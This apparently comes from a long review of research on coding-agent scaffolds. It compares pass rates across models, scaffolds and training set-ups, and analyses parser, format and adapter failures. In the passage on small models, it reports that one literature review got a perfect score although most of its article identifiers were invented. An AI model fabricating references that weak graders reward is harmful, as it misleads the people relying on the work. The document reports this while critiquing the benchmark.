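| A valid patch that fails the tests | Wrong fix | A closer look at what the patch changed |

How a run ends may not show why it failed, because one failure can cause another. A model that repeats a failing command 40 times may hit the step limit, but a higher limit would only let it repeat the command more times. A run with no edit may have ended because the model chose to stop or because it filled its context window while reading. The developer therefore has to find where the run first went wrong.

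Fan and colleagues used this principle to classify failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5 labelled each run with the first stage that failed: finding the file, finding the lines, writing the patch or verifying it. On a sample of 50 failures, its agreement with three human annotators ranged from 87.5% to 100%.

With planning, the full set of tools and a 128,000-token context window, 56.3% of Nemotron-3 30B's failures began when it did not find the right file. For the 550B model, this share was 16.4%, while 64.9% of its failures began with the patch. Better search tools might therefore help the smaller model, but would do little for most of the larger model's failures.

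Token counts can help select trajectories to inspect, but they are ambiguous. A run that used very few tokens may have been efficient or may have stopped before doing any work, and one that used very many may have tackled a hard task or repeated steps without making progress. Kimi K2.7's low-scoring runs on ClawMark in Pi and Codex CLI were also among those that used the fewest tokens.

None of these signs proves that the model would have done better without the loop. To test that, a developer can take the failed tasks whose relevant file is known, put the file in the prompt and ask for the code in one reply. If many of the answers pass, the model could write the code and the scaffold was preventing it.

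## Do larger and stronger models gain more from a scaffold?

Stronger models gain more from a scaffold up to a point, after which the gains tend to shrink. A scaffold helps only if the model can use its tools, and it adds little when the model can solve the task without it. The turning point depends on the task and the scaffold, and parameter count predicts it poorly.

In the CodeAgent paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that "more advanced LLMs exhibit greater improvements". Later papers often find the reverse. Hu and colleagues conclude that elaborate scaffolds mainly compensate for weaker models in issue repair. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *LongHarness Bench* that weaker models tend to gain more.

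Some of this conflict comes from mixing up two comparisons. CodeAgent compared a scaffold with direct generation, which measures the value of having tools and a loop. Hu and colleagues compared the elaborate scaffold OpenCode with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The minimal scaffold already lets the model search, edit and run tests through the shell, so their comparison measures only the value of OpenCode's extra structure. A model could, for example, gain 40 points from having a shell and nothing more from OpenCode. But Pham and colleagues also used direct generation as their baseline and still disagree with CodeAgent, so this distinction doesn't explain all of the conflict.

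### Gains as a share of failures

Gains in points are hard to compare across models, because a model that already solves 80% of the tasks can gain at most 20 points. One correction is to divide the gain by the number of tasks the model failed without the scaffold. If a model solves $d$ of $N$ tasks under direct generation and $s$ in the scaffold, this share is

$$\frac{s-d}{N-d}$$

On CodeAgentBench, GPT-4-turbo solved 22 of 101 tasks directly and 38 under the fixed rules. The gain of 16 tasks is 20% of the 79 it had failed.

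| Model | Parameters | Net gain, of tasks failed directly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | unpublished | 16 of 79 | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | unpublished | 12 of 81 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-33B | 33B | 11 of 87 | 13% |
| GPT-3-davinci | 175B | 8 of 84 | 10% |
| WizardCoder-34B | 34B | 5 of 99 | 5% |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 34B | 3 of 99 | 3% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 70B | 2 of 90 | 2% |
| Claude-2 | unpublished | 2 of 92 | 2% |
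| Vicuna-13B | 13B | 0 of 100 | 0% |

Models with higher pass rates under direct generation tended to gain more from a scaffold, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 between pass rate and the share gained. Parameter count is a worse predictor. DeepSeek has less than half as many parameters as LLaMA2-70B, but the share it gained was about six times as large. Random error in the direct scores can't explain the correlation, because a score that was too high by chance would make a model look stronger and its gain look smaller. However, several of the gains are only two to five tasks, so the order in the lower half of the table is unreliable.

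Whether a stronger or weaker model appears to gain more from a scaffold can depend on how the gain is measured. On HumanEval, DeepSeek had the highest direct pass rate of the four models tested and the smallest gain, 6.1 percentage points. CodeLLaMA had the lowest direct pass rate and gained 7.9 points. But the scaffold corrected 29% of DeepSeek's failures and 16% of CodeLLaMA's.

### Direct generation with all the material in the prompt

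CodeAgent's models were too weak to show what happens near the top of the scale, since even GPT-4-turbo failed 78% of the tasks without tools. Pham and colleagues later tested five models from 2026. Each of their four tasks requires the model to search a large body of material, and the direct condition puts all of it in the prompt. This removes the main weakness of CodeAgent's baseline, which never saw the repository's code.

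Two of the four tasks concern programs. In one, the model must find all pairs that behave the same among 200 Python programs. In the other, it must reconstruct an eight-step computation from 320 shuffled records of earlier function calls and their outputs. The remaining two tasks involve facts about people and contradictions between memos. No task requires new code as the answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about code generation.

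The table shows accuracy averaged over the four tasks. Pham and colleagues tested four scaffolds, and the best for each model was one of the two shown.

| Model | Direct | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% | 25.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 68.0% | 40.5% |

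GPT-5.6 Sol gained at most 8 points from a scaffold, compared with 33 for GLM-5.3 and 38.5 for Qwen. Sol had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, because its best scaffold closed 20% of the gap to full accuracy, while GLM's closed 36%. OpenCode lowered Sol's average by 19.5 points. In the search for equivalent programs, Sol found the complete set of pairs in 44% of cases when answering directly and in none with OpenCode.

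Kimi and Qwen both scored zero without a scaffold, but only Qwen gained much from one. A score of zero doesn't show whether a model was close to solving the tasks or nowhere near. The direct pass rate predicted gains fairly well in CodeAgent, but it can't predict which of two models that both score zero will gain more.

Model size is also a poor guide to how much a scaffold helps on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Guo and colleagues list Llama 3.1-8B at 5.6% on its own and 48.5% in a scaffold, and the much larger Llama 3-70B at 7.6% and 10.1%. These figures do not show that small models gain more, because they come from different teams' complete systems, which also differ in training data.

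### An elaborate scaffold against a minimal one

Hu and colleagues tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They ranked the models by a published coding index and turned off thinking mode. The results depended on the task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Effect of OpenCode, Qwen | Effect of OpenCode, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 300 | Lead falls from 6.00 points to 2.67 | Little gain, then larger gains, then a lead of two tasks |
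| ProgramBench | 70 | Consistent help only for the newest models | Consistent help only for the newest models |
| GitTaskBench | 54 | Starts to help at Qwen3.6-Max | Starts to help at DeepSeek-V3.1 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the Qwen models gained less from OpenCode as they improved. With Qwen3-Max, the weakest, OpenCode solved 18 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, and with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest, it solved eight more.

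The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern. OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 little, helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of the tasks in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues call this a threshold effect, arguing that some models are too weak to benefit from a complex scaffold and others are strong enough to do without it.

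V4-Pro made almost no net gain with OpenCode, and a ceiling effect cannot explain this. The model left about 66% of the tasks unsolved in either scaffold, far more than the share that OpenAI considers broken, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

The narrowing of the gap among the Qwen models is less certain. If exactly one of the two scaffolds solved the task in 40 of the 300 cases with each model, the change of 3.3 points would have a standard error of about 3 points. The first and last models alone would then be weak evidence of a trend, but the gradual narrowing across the models between them makes it more believable.

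Hu and colleagues also collected results for Claude models from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table shows each scaffold's lead over mini-SWE-agent and, in brackets, that lead as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.60 points (29%) | 5.47 points (16%) | – |
| SWE-agent | 9.60 points (20%) | 4.07 points (12%) | – |
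| Tools | 10.40 points (22%) | 7.47 points (21%) | 5.60 points (17%) |

The leads of OpenHands and SWE-agent shrank by either measure. The Tools entry corrected nearly the same share of failures with both Sonnet models, so its lead was smaller with the newer one mostly because mini-SWE-agent's score improved. These are leaderboard entries, so their settings may also differ.

On ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch, the trend reversed, and only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode. On the full set of 200 tasks, it raised the average score by 8.80 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 7.34 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had gained almost nothing from it on issue repair.

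In GitTaskBench, an agent must use an existing repository to complete a practical job, and the weaker models again could not take advantage of OpenCode. The exact turning points are doubtful, though, because six tasks on this benchmark make a difference of 11 points.

Hu and colleagues suggest that issue repair needs less support because it follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes only a few files. Developers may also have trained recent models specifically on such tasks. If training is the reason, OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench should shrink once developers train models on that kind of work too.

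Judging by the trajectories, stronger models use the extra tools by making more calls in each step. With all five Qwen models, OpenCode took 36 to 38 steps per task on SWE-bench Pro, but tool calls rose from 40 with the weakest model to 72 with the strongest, or about two per step. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only nine steps and eight tool calls in OpenCode but wrote almost 21,000 tokens. It seems to have reasoned at length without exploring much of the repository.

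### Five scaffolds on very small models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four models of 0.75, 1.9, 3.7 and 4.7 billion parameters, all small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. They used five scaffolds and 18 tasks. Scores range from 0 to 1 and give partial credit, so they are not pass rates.

| Scaffold | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B |
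|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.762 | 0.968 |
| Pi | 0.172 | 0.409 | 0.714 | 0.893 |
| goose | 0.186 | 0.372 | 0.262 | 0.718 |
| OpenCode | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.632 |
| mini-swe-agent | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.279 | 0.150 |

With the smallest model, the best scaffold scored 0.664 and the worst scored 0.012. Mingbird with the 0.75B model scored slightly higher than OpenCode with a model six times as large.

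Wang and Huang built Mingbird and also wrote the tasks and the scoring program. Mingbird scored 0.503 and 0.431 in two further collections with the 0.75B model, so its first score was probably high by chance. But its lead over goose was about as large as before when they ran both again.

Many of the tasks, such as mapping a research literature, choosing a product and designing a course, are not pure coding. Of the 117 checks, 44 only test whether a file exists, and two run a test file or a script. One literature review received a perfect score although 22 of its 28 article identifiers were invented. The scores therefore mainly measure whether a scaffold can get a small model to produce the requested files.

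Mingbird did better largely because it kept runs from getting stuck. In one task, the 0.75B model in Pi tried to list a directory 274 times, and 273 of the calls were identical. Each call returned the same error until the errors filled the context window. In Mingbird, the same model scored 0.786 on this task after the scaffold blocked the repeated call and cleared part of the history.

Wang and Huang then switched off only the rule that blocks repeated calls. Mingbird's average score with the 0.75B model fell by 0.411. On eight of the 18 tasks where it had produced at least one requested file, it now produced none, and no task changed in the other direction (p = 0.008). The size of the drop is uncertain because individual task scores moved by an average of 0.37 between reruns, but the experiment shows that even a very weak model can benefit from a simple safeguard.

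A small amount of structure can also make results worse. In *It's Not the Size*, Cho (2026) tested three models of two to three billion parameters with a plain prompt, a minimal wrapper of tags, and a pipeline that plans, executes, verifies and recovers. Two of the models did worse with the minimal wrapper than with the plain prompt. With the full pipeline, Gemma4 E2B reached a 95.2% success rate on 21 tasks.

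Slightly larger models can be just as sensitive to the scaffold. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 on terminal tasks in a scaffold designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands. The paper suggests that small models have more trouble following complex tool formats.

### Why the ladder gives no verdict on the trend

In the results by model size, whether scaffolds matter more for small models depends on which scaffolds one compares. Wang and Huang calculated four measures on the 15 tasks with usable results in every condition.

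| Difference in score | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scaffold minus worst | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.791 | 0.782 |
| The same, without mini-swe-agent | 0.533 | 0.286 | 0.791 | 0.318 |
| Mingbird minus goose | 0.523 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.262 |
| Mingbird minus its best rival | 0.461 | 0.246 | −0.061 | 0.071 |

The values in the first row seem to rise because mini-swe-agent stays near the lowest possible score. It requires every reply to contain a shell command in a particular format, and at least 15 of its 18 runs with each of the three Qwen models ended in format errors. The other scaffolds improved with larger models but mini-swe-agent could not, so the gap between the best and worst scaffolds stayed wide.

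The last row falls, and it is the only row whose slope across all four sizes is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the fall mostly reflects Pi's rise from 0.172 to 0.893 across the four models. Mingbird started much higher and had less room to improve.

A ceiling also shrinks the measured differences between scaffolds with the 4.7B model. Mingbird and goose both got perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, so those tasks could not be used to tell which was better. The apparent peak at 3.7B reflects a change of model family as well as size, because that model is from IBM's Granite family and the other three are Qwen models.

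The experiment therefore shows large differences between scaffolds at every model size, but not whether those differences grow or shrink with model size. It also has no direct-generation condition, so it can't show how much any model gained from a scaffold.

### A preregistered prediction on another kind of task

GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan first. One uses a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress, and the other writes a plan and then executes it. Before collecting data, Starace registered the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

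The study used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts each. A software fault at the provider ended some Claude runs early. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst scaffold, first without the affected runs and then, for Level 2, with failed runs counted as wrong answers.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, failed runs counted as wrong |
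|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, as predicted. On the harder ones, Opus had the largest gap, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The scaffolds' effects differed significantly between models, but the overall direction contradicted the prediction.

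The 28-point gap may overstate the value of the extra structure, because the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools and gave Opus similar advantages over ReAct, so either the planning or the tools could be responsible. Excluding the faulty runs may have biased the figure further, since the fault affected runs that fetched web pages, which may have involved harder questions.

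A large gap also does not always mean a large gain. On the easier questions, the weak model, Haiku, had a wide gap mainly because planning first and then executing reduced its accuracy to 22.6%.

### Too weak, then helped, then able to do without

These results are easier to reconcile if a scaffold has two opposite effects. It rescues some tasks that the model would otherwise fail, and it spoils some that the model would otherwise solve. Let $d$ now be the pass rate without the scaffold, $r$ the share of failed tasks that the scaffold rescues, and $h$ the share of solved tasks that it spoils. The change in pass rate is then

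$$(1-d)\,r - d\,h$$

Suppose the scaffold makes each of three models fail 10% of the tasks it could solve alone. The weak model solves 5% of all tasks alone. It uses the tools badly, so the scaffold fixes only 5% of its failures, for a net gain of about 4 percentage points. The medium model solves 30% alone, and the scaffold fixes 40% of its failures, for a net gain of 25 points. The strong model solves 85% alone. Even if the scaffold fixes half of its failures, its score drops by one point, because it fails so few tasks alone that the fixes don't make up for the newly failed tasks.

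The two opposed claims could therefore both be true, but of different models. The models tested with CodeAgent ranged from the first stage to the second, so the stronger ones gained more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet may lie between the second stage and the third. The same formula can compare an elaborate scaffold with a minimal one if $d$ is the pass rate with the minimal scaffold.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. A stronger model leaves fewer errors for the scaffold to correct, and the scaffold has to intervene more selectively to avoid changing answers that were already right.

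The DeepSeek results on SWE-bench Pro fit the three stages well, as do most of the results on reconstructing a computation from records. With OpenCode, accuracy rose from 0% to 6% for Kimi-K2.6, from 0% to 92% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 38% to 84% for GLM-5.3, and from 94% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose accuracy fell from 28% to 18% although it had plenty of failures to correct. The component experiments by Fan and colleagues fit in part, because planning and typed tools both helped the smallest Nemotron model most on SWE-bench Verified.

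The small-model results complicate the first stage, because a model can be too weak for one scaffold but not for another. A 0.75B model achieved almost nothing in mini-swe-agent but did useful work in Mingbird. Skill with tools is also separate from skill at writing code. In the Django experiment by Shibaev and colleagues, two 32B models did about equally well in a single reply, but performance fell far less in the ten-step loop for the one trained for agent work.

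Even for a single model, success can fall and then rise as a scaffold adds structure. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-122B succeeded on 87.5% of tasks in a light scaffold, 75.0% in a medium one and 91.7% in a strict one. Its explanation is that partial instructions may give the model conflicting signals. However, the percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 tasks, in which case the best and worst scaffolds were four tasks apart.

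*Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes a related curve for the amount of scaffolding a task needs, but doesn't test it. Under this hypothesis, an agent can't work at all without a basic loop and tools. The first few tools then bring rapid gains, and further additions improve safety or convenience more than the completion rate. The hypothesis also predicts a higher minimum for complex tasks.

The three-stage account has the same weakness, because it can fit almost any result after the fact if its thresholds can move with every task and scaffold. It does make one testable prediction, that the largest gains should shift to stronger models on harder tasks. The contrasts between issue repair and ProgramBench and between GAIA's two levels support this prediction, but neither was designed to test it.

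A proper test would measure the same models on easy and hard versions of the same kind of task, using direct generation, a minimal scaffold and an elaborate one. Wang and Huang add three requirements for measuring a trend with model size: no scaffold can remain at the lowest possible score, the strongest model must not have already mastered the tasks, and the test must use either two model families at every size or a single family throughout.

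## Why do models of similar size respond differently to the same scaffold?

Models of similar size respond differently mostly because they learned different tools, formats and habits in training. In one experiment, matching the training scaffold to the scaffold in use raised the score by about 32 points. But some of the largest gaps arise because software between the model and the scaffold fails to pass on the model's output. A low score for one pairing is therefore weak evidence about the model until someone has read the logs.

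### How training ties a model to a scaffold

Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded trajectories. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, had two large "teacher" models attempt GitHub issues in mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. They kept about 107,000 trajectories, with an average of 47.5 steps each. For a successful trajectory, training adjusts the smaller model to increase

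$$\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$$

where $a_t$ is what the teacher wrote at step $t$, including its reasoning and tool call, and $c_t$ is everything that came before. The sum leaves out the tool results, so the model does not learn to predict them. But they are still part of $c_t$, along with the scaffold's instructions and error messages. A trajectory from OpenHands therefore teaches the model how to track down a bug and how to operate OpenHands, and nothing in the formula separates the two.

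In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, and training makes the actions from its successful attempts more likely. A common method compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all the attempts took place in one scaffold, a habit that works only there earns the same reward as a good debugging method.

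Training also teaches a model a particular format. A model reads a single string of text, and a chat template determines how the instructions, tool declarations, calls and results appear in that string. Some templates write calls as JSON, others in XML-style tags or as Python. A parser on the server then extracts the call from the model's reply. A model trained on only one template may keep using that template's format when the scaffold needs a different one.

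The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) tests how accurately ten models follow the tool-call formats of five scaffolds. Four of the models show the range of accuracy.

| Model | Worst format | Best format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0% | 84.0% | 49.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 100.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0% | 98.0% | 92.7% |

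The Qwen Team wrote this test and trained its own model for the skill, so the ranking is not neutral. Comparing one model's results across formats is more informative. GLM-4.7 followed one format every time and another never, a difference that its programming ability cannot explain. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of training data, using more templates raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified.

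### A crossed test

Peng and colleagues trained separate models on mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands trajectories, then ran each model in both scaffolds. According to *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the models' pass rates on SWE-bench Verified were 53.5% and 57.9% in the scaffold they were trained on, and 19.0% and 28.0% in the other.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the pass rate of the model trained in scaffold $i$ and run in scaffold $j$. The value of a match is then

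$$\frac{(s_{AA} + s_{BB}) - (s_{AB} + s_{BA})}{2} = \frac{(53.5 + 57.9) - (19.0 + 28.0)}{2} = 32.2 \text{ points}$$

If scaffold A is simply better than B, it raises one matched score and one mismatched score by the same amount, so the advantage cancels when the mismatched scores are subtracted from the matched ones. Any advantage from better training data cancels too. The remaining difference reflects the fit between training and scaffold, but it doesn't show whether that fit lies in the format, the tools or the style of work.

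How well training transfers between two scaffolds may depend on the direction. In the Qwen Team's experiments, training on OpenHands trajectories transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent trajectories transferred moderately well to OpenHands.

### Fine-tuned models away from home

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared four fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Nebius and SWE-Lego were fine-tuned only on OpenHands trajectories, SERA was trained with a different pipeline, and Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in several formats. The table gives percentage pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, with each starting model above the models fine-tuned from it.

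| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (start) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (start) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The fine-tuned Nebius model lost 29.3 points when moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, while its starting model lost 11.2. Every fine-tuned model has a wider spread across scaffolds than its starting model, and Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence.

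This is true when the loss is measured in points, but a model with a low score has fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B kept 28% of its OpenHands score when run in mini-swe-agent. The three models derived from it kept between 31% and 71%, so each lost a smaller share of its score than Qwen3-32B did.

Subtracting the starting model's score in each scaffold gives a more informative comparison. Fine-tuning raised the pass rate in 15 of the 16 combinations, so it usually still helped in a new scaffold, but by less. Nebius gained 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, which fits a model that had largely learned to use OpenHands. But SWE-Lego gained 23.6 points in OpenHands and 29.6 in mini-swe-agent, which it was not trained in, so the skill learned in one scaffold is not always tied to that scaffold.

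The one loss, SWE-Lego's 8.4% in OpenCode, was a format failure. OpenCode's parser could not read the model's tool calls, and most runs contained no usable action. The OpenHands scores for all four fine-tuned models are previously published figures, so different settings may account for part of the drop in other scaffolds.

Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models mainly absorb a scaffold's way of planning. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code runs by GLM-4.7, each with a plan followed by its execution. Without a separate planning turn at test time, the pass rate rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, so less than half of the gain carried over to the other scaffolds. It is unclear whether what carried over was planning because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not train a comparison model on the same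 number of successful runs without plans.

### Reinforcement learning in several scaffolds

If training in one scaffold fits a model narrowly to that scaffold, training in several might give it a more general skill. Le and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned it on successful trajectories from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks in the same four scaffolds.

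They compared two ways of forming the groups for the reward formula. Suppose four attempts at a task in OpenHands all pass and four in Aider all fail. If each scaffold has its own group, every reward equals its group's mean, so all eight weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If the eight attempts form one group, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the OpenHands attempts have a weight of +1 and the Aider attempts −1. The model can then learn from the rewards, but part of what it learns is to act the way it does in OpenHands.

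Averaged over the four training scaffolds, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by only 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 points with pooled groups. After correction for multiple comparisons, the 0.77-point gain is compatible with zero. In a simple ReAct loop that the model had not trained in, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. The choice of scaffold mattered far more, with average pass rates ranging from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands.

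Training in several scaffolds may still help. In this study the training hardly changed the model's behaviour, since the mix of searching, editing and testing within a scaffold was almost identical before and after reinforcement learning. The study also has no version of the model trained in a single scaffold, so the effect of using several cannot be isolated.

Other projects that Le and colleagues cite had larger effects. Polar, a training system, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3.5-4B separately in four scaffolds and tested each resulting model in the scaffold used to train it. The pass rate rose by 22.6 points in Codex CLI and by 0.6 in Qwen Code. Qwen models may already have been well adapted to Qwen Code, which would have left little to gain there. In OpenForgeRL, training in one scaffold other than Codex raised the Codex score on personal-assistant tasks by 4.6 points, while training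 in three scaffolds, including Codex, raised it by 20.3.

### Two 8B models

Le and colleagues also ran Seed-Coder-8B, a model of the same size from another family, and compared it with Qwen3-8B before applying their own training. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Scaffold | Seed-Coder-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ReAct loop | 5.00% | 4.07% |
| SWE-agent | 0.60% | 4.03% |
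| Aider | 0.62% | 2.59% |
| OpenHands | no patches | 8.13% |
| Qwen Code | no patches | 7.44% |

Seed-Coder and Qwen3-8B scored about the same in the simple loop, and the difference of 0.93 points could be chance. With SWE-agent, Seed-Coder scored 4.4 points lower than in the simple loop, while Qwen3-8B scored almost the same in both. A general difference in ability would have shown in the simple loop too, so something about SWE-agent must work poorly with Seed-Coder.

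The missing patches came from a scaffold error, which ended all 1,000 of Seed-Coder's runs in OpenHands and all 1,000 in Qwen Code. Qwen3-8B hit the same error in 61 of 1,000 runs in OpenHands and 287 of 999 in Qwen Code. A failure rate of 100% suggests an incompatibility, and Le and colleagues rightly record these pairings as unmeasurable rather than as zero. They do not identify the cause, but it may be Seed-Coder's smaller context window, which holds 32,768 tokens compared with Qwen3-8B's 40,960.

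### Four compact models in five scaffolds

For *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, Zarzycki (2026) chose four models of similar size and general design. All are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. They have 21 to 32 billion parameters and use 3 to 4 billion for each token. Each model attempted 413 issues from SWE-bench-Live, most of them in languages other than Python, once in each scaffold. The table gives the number solved.

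| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | DeepSeek's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61 | 67 | 63 | 102 | 101 |
| Nemotron-Nano-3 | 14 | 14 | 89 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 20 | 2 | 59 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 | 66 | 57 | 94 | 49 | 61 |

Nemotron beat Qwen in mini-SWE-agent and lost to it in SWE-agent, so neither model is better in general. The Gemma row and the DeepSeek column were run in separate batches under somewhat different conditions, but this reversal does not depend on them.

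Nemotron did far better in two of the five scaffolds Zarzycki tested than in the other three, but the results don't show whether its training or the scaffolds' stopping rules explain the difference. It was trained on trajectories from OpenHands, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, which include both of the scaffolds where it did well. Those two also end a run only when the model explicitly submits, whereas the other three end it at the first reply without a tool call. In Codex CLI, one of those three, Nemotron took an executable action on only 155 of 412 tasks.

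gpt-oss solved 59 tasks in SWE-agent but only 2 in mini-SWE-agent, where it ran into trouble before starting work on the issue. mini-SWE-agent looks for one shell command, in a marked code block, in the model's visible reply. gpt-oss's output format, Harmony, has separate channels for reasoning and for the visible reply, and in some calls the model wrote only reasoning, which left no command to run. SWE-agent accepts structured calls. In 54 of the 59 cases where only one of the two scaffolds succeeded, at least one of the runs had never attempted an edit.

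gpt-oss also had a habit that cost it time in Codex CLI. The prompt told the model to edit files with a tool called `apply_patch`, which the scaffold usually did not offer. Zarzycki followed 82 gpt-oss runs and 285 Qwen runs after an identical refusal. gpt-oss asked for the missing tool again in 91.5% of its runs, and Qwen in 7.7%. Within three model calls, 56.5% of the Qwen runs had attempted an edit by another route, compared with 24.4% for gpt-oss. Most gpt-oss runs did get there eventually. OpenAI makes both gpt-oss and Codex CLI, so the model may well have learned this tool in training, but the study does not test that.

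Gemma acted on all 411 comparable tasks in both scaffolds, but it finished with a patch on 345 of them in mini-SWE-agent and 195 in SWE-agent. About a quarter of the patches passed in each scaffold, so the gap in solved tasks comes from how often Gemma produced a patch.

Interface problems don't explain all of the differences between pairings. Zarzycki removed the three pairings with the worst interface problems (gpt-oss in mini-SWE-agent, and Nemotron in Codex CLI and OpenCode) and repeated the statistical test. The effect of a scaffold still depended on the model, with a p-value of about one in a billion.

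### Devstral-Small and the rival explanations

Mistral AI developed Devstral-Small with All Hands AI, whose engineers maintain OpenHands. In the factorial study by Zhao and colleagues, Devstral-Small solved 54 of 100 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 6 fewer tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, and GLM-4.7-Flash solved 7 more. Devstral-Small's drop is what one would expect from a model built around one scaffold, but several other explanations should be checked.

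GLM-4.7-Flash ran with its thinking mode on, and the other two models ran without one. Thinking might help explain why GLM's scores were so even across the four agent loops (42 to 51). It cannot explain why Devstral lost 32 tasks while Qwen lost 6, since both ran without it. A direct test would be to run one model in both scaffolds with thinking on and then off.

**Parsing.** Each model had the same server settings in every scaffold, including the parser for its tool calls. Devstral's score of 54 in OpenHands is also close to its published 53.6% on the full benchmark, so the server was not generally corrupting its output. Only 19 of Devstral's 405 failures across all six scaffolds were labelled as communication failures between model and scaffold. Even if all 19 had happened in mini-SWE-agent and would otherwise have been successes, a gap of 13 tasks would remain. However, models assigned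 these labels, and they might have put a run that kept sending unreadable commands under "no progress" instead.

Some scaffolds need an adapter, which is extra code that connects them to a particular server, and a fault in it can make a model look weak. Thangarajah and colleagues had to drop Codex CLI from their study because it froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no patches, although the adapter reported every call as successful. Zhao and colleagues' mini-SWE-agent set-up was not broken in this way, since the other two models solved 57 and 49 tasks in it.

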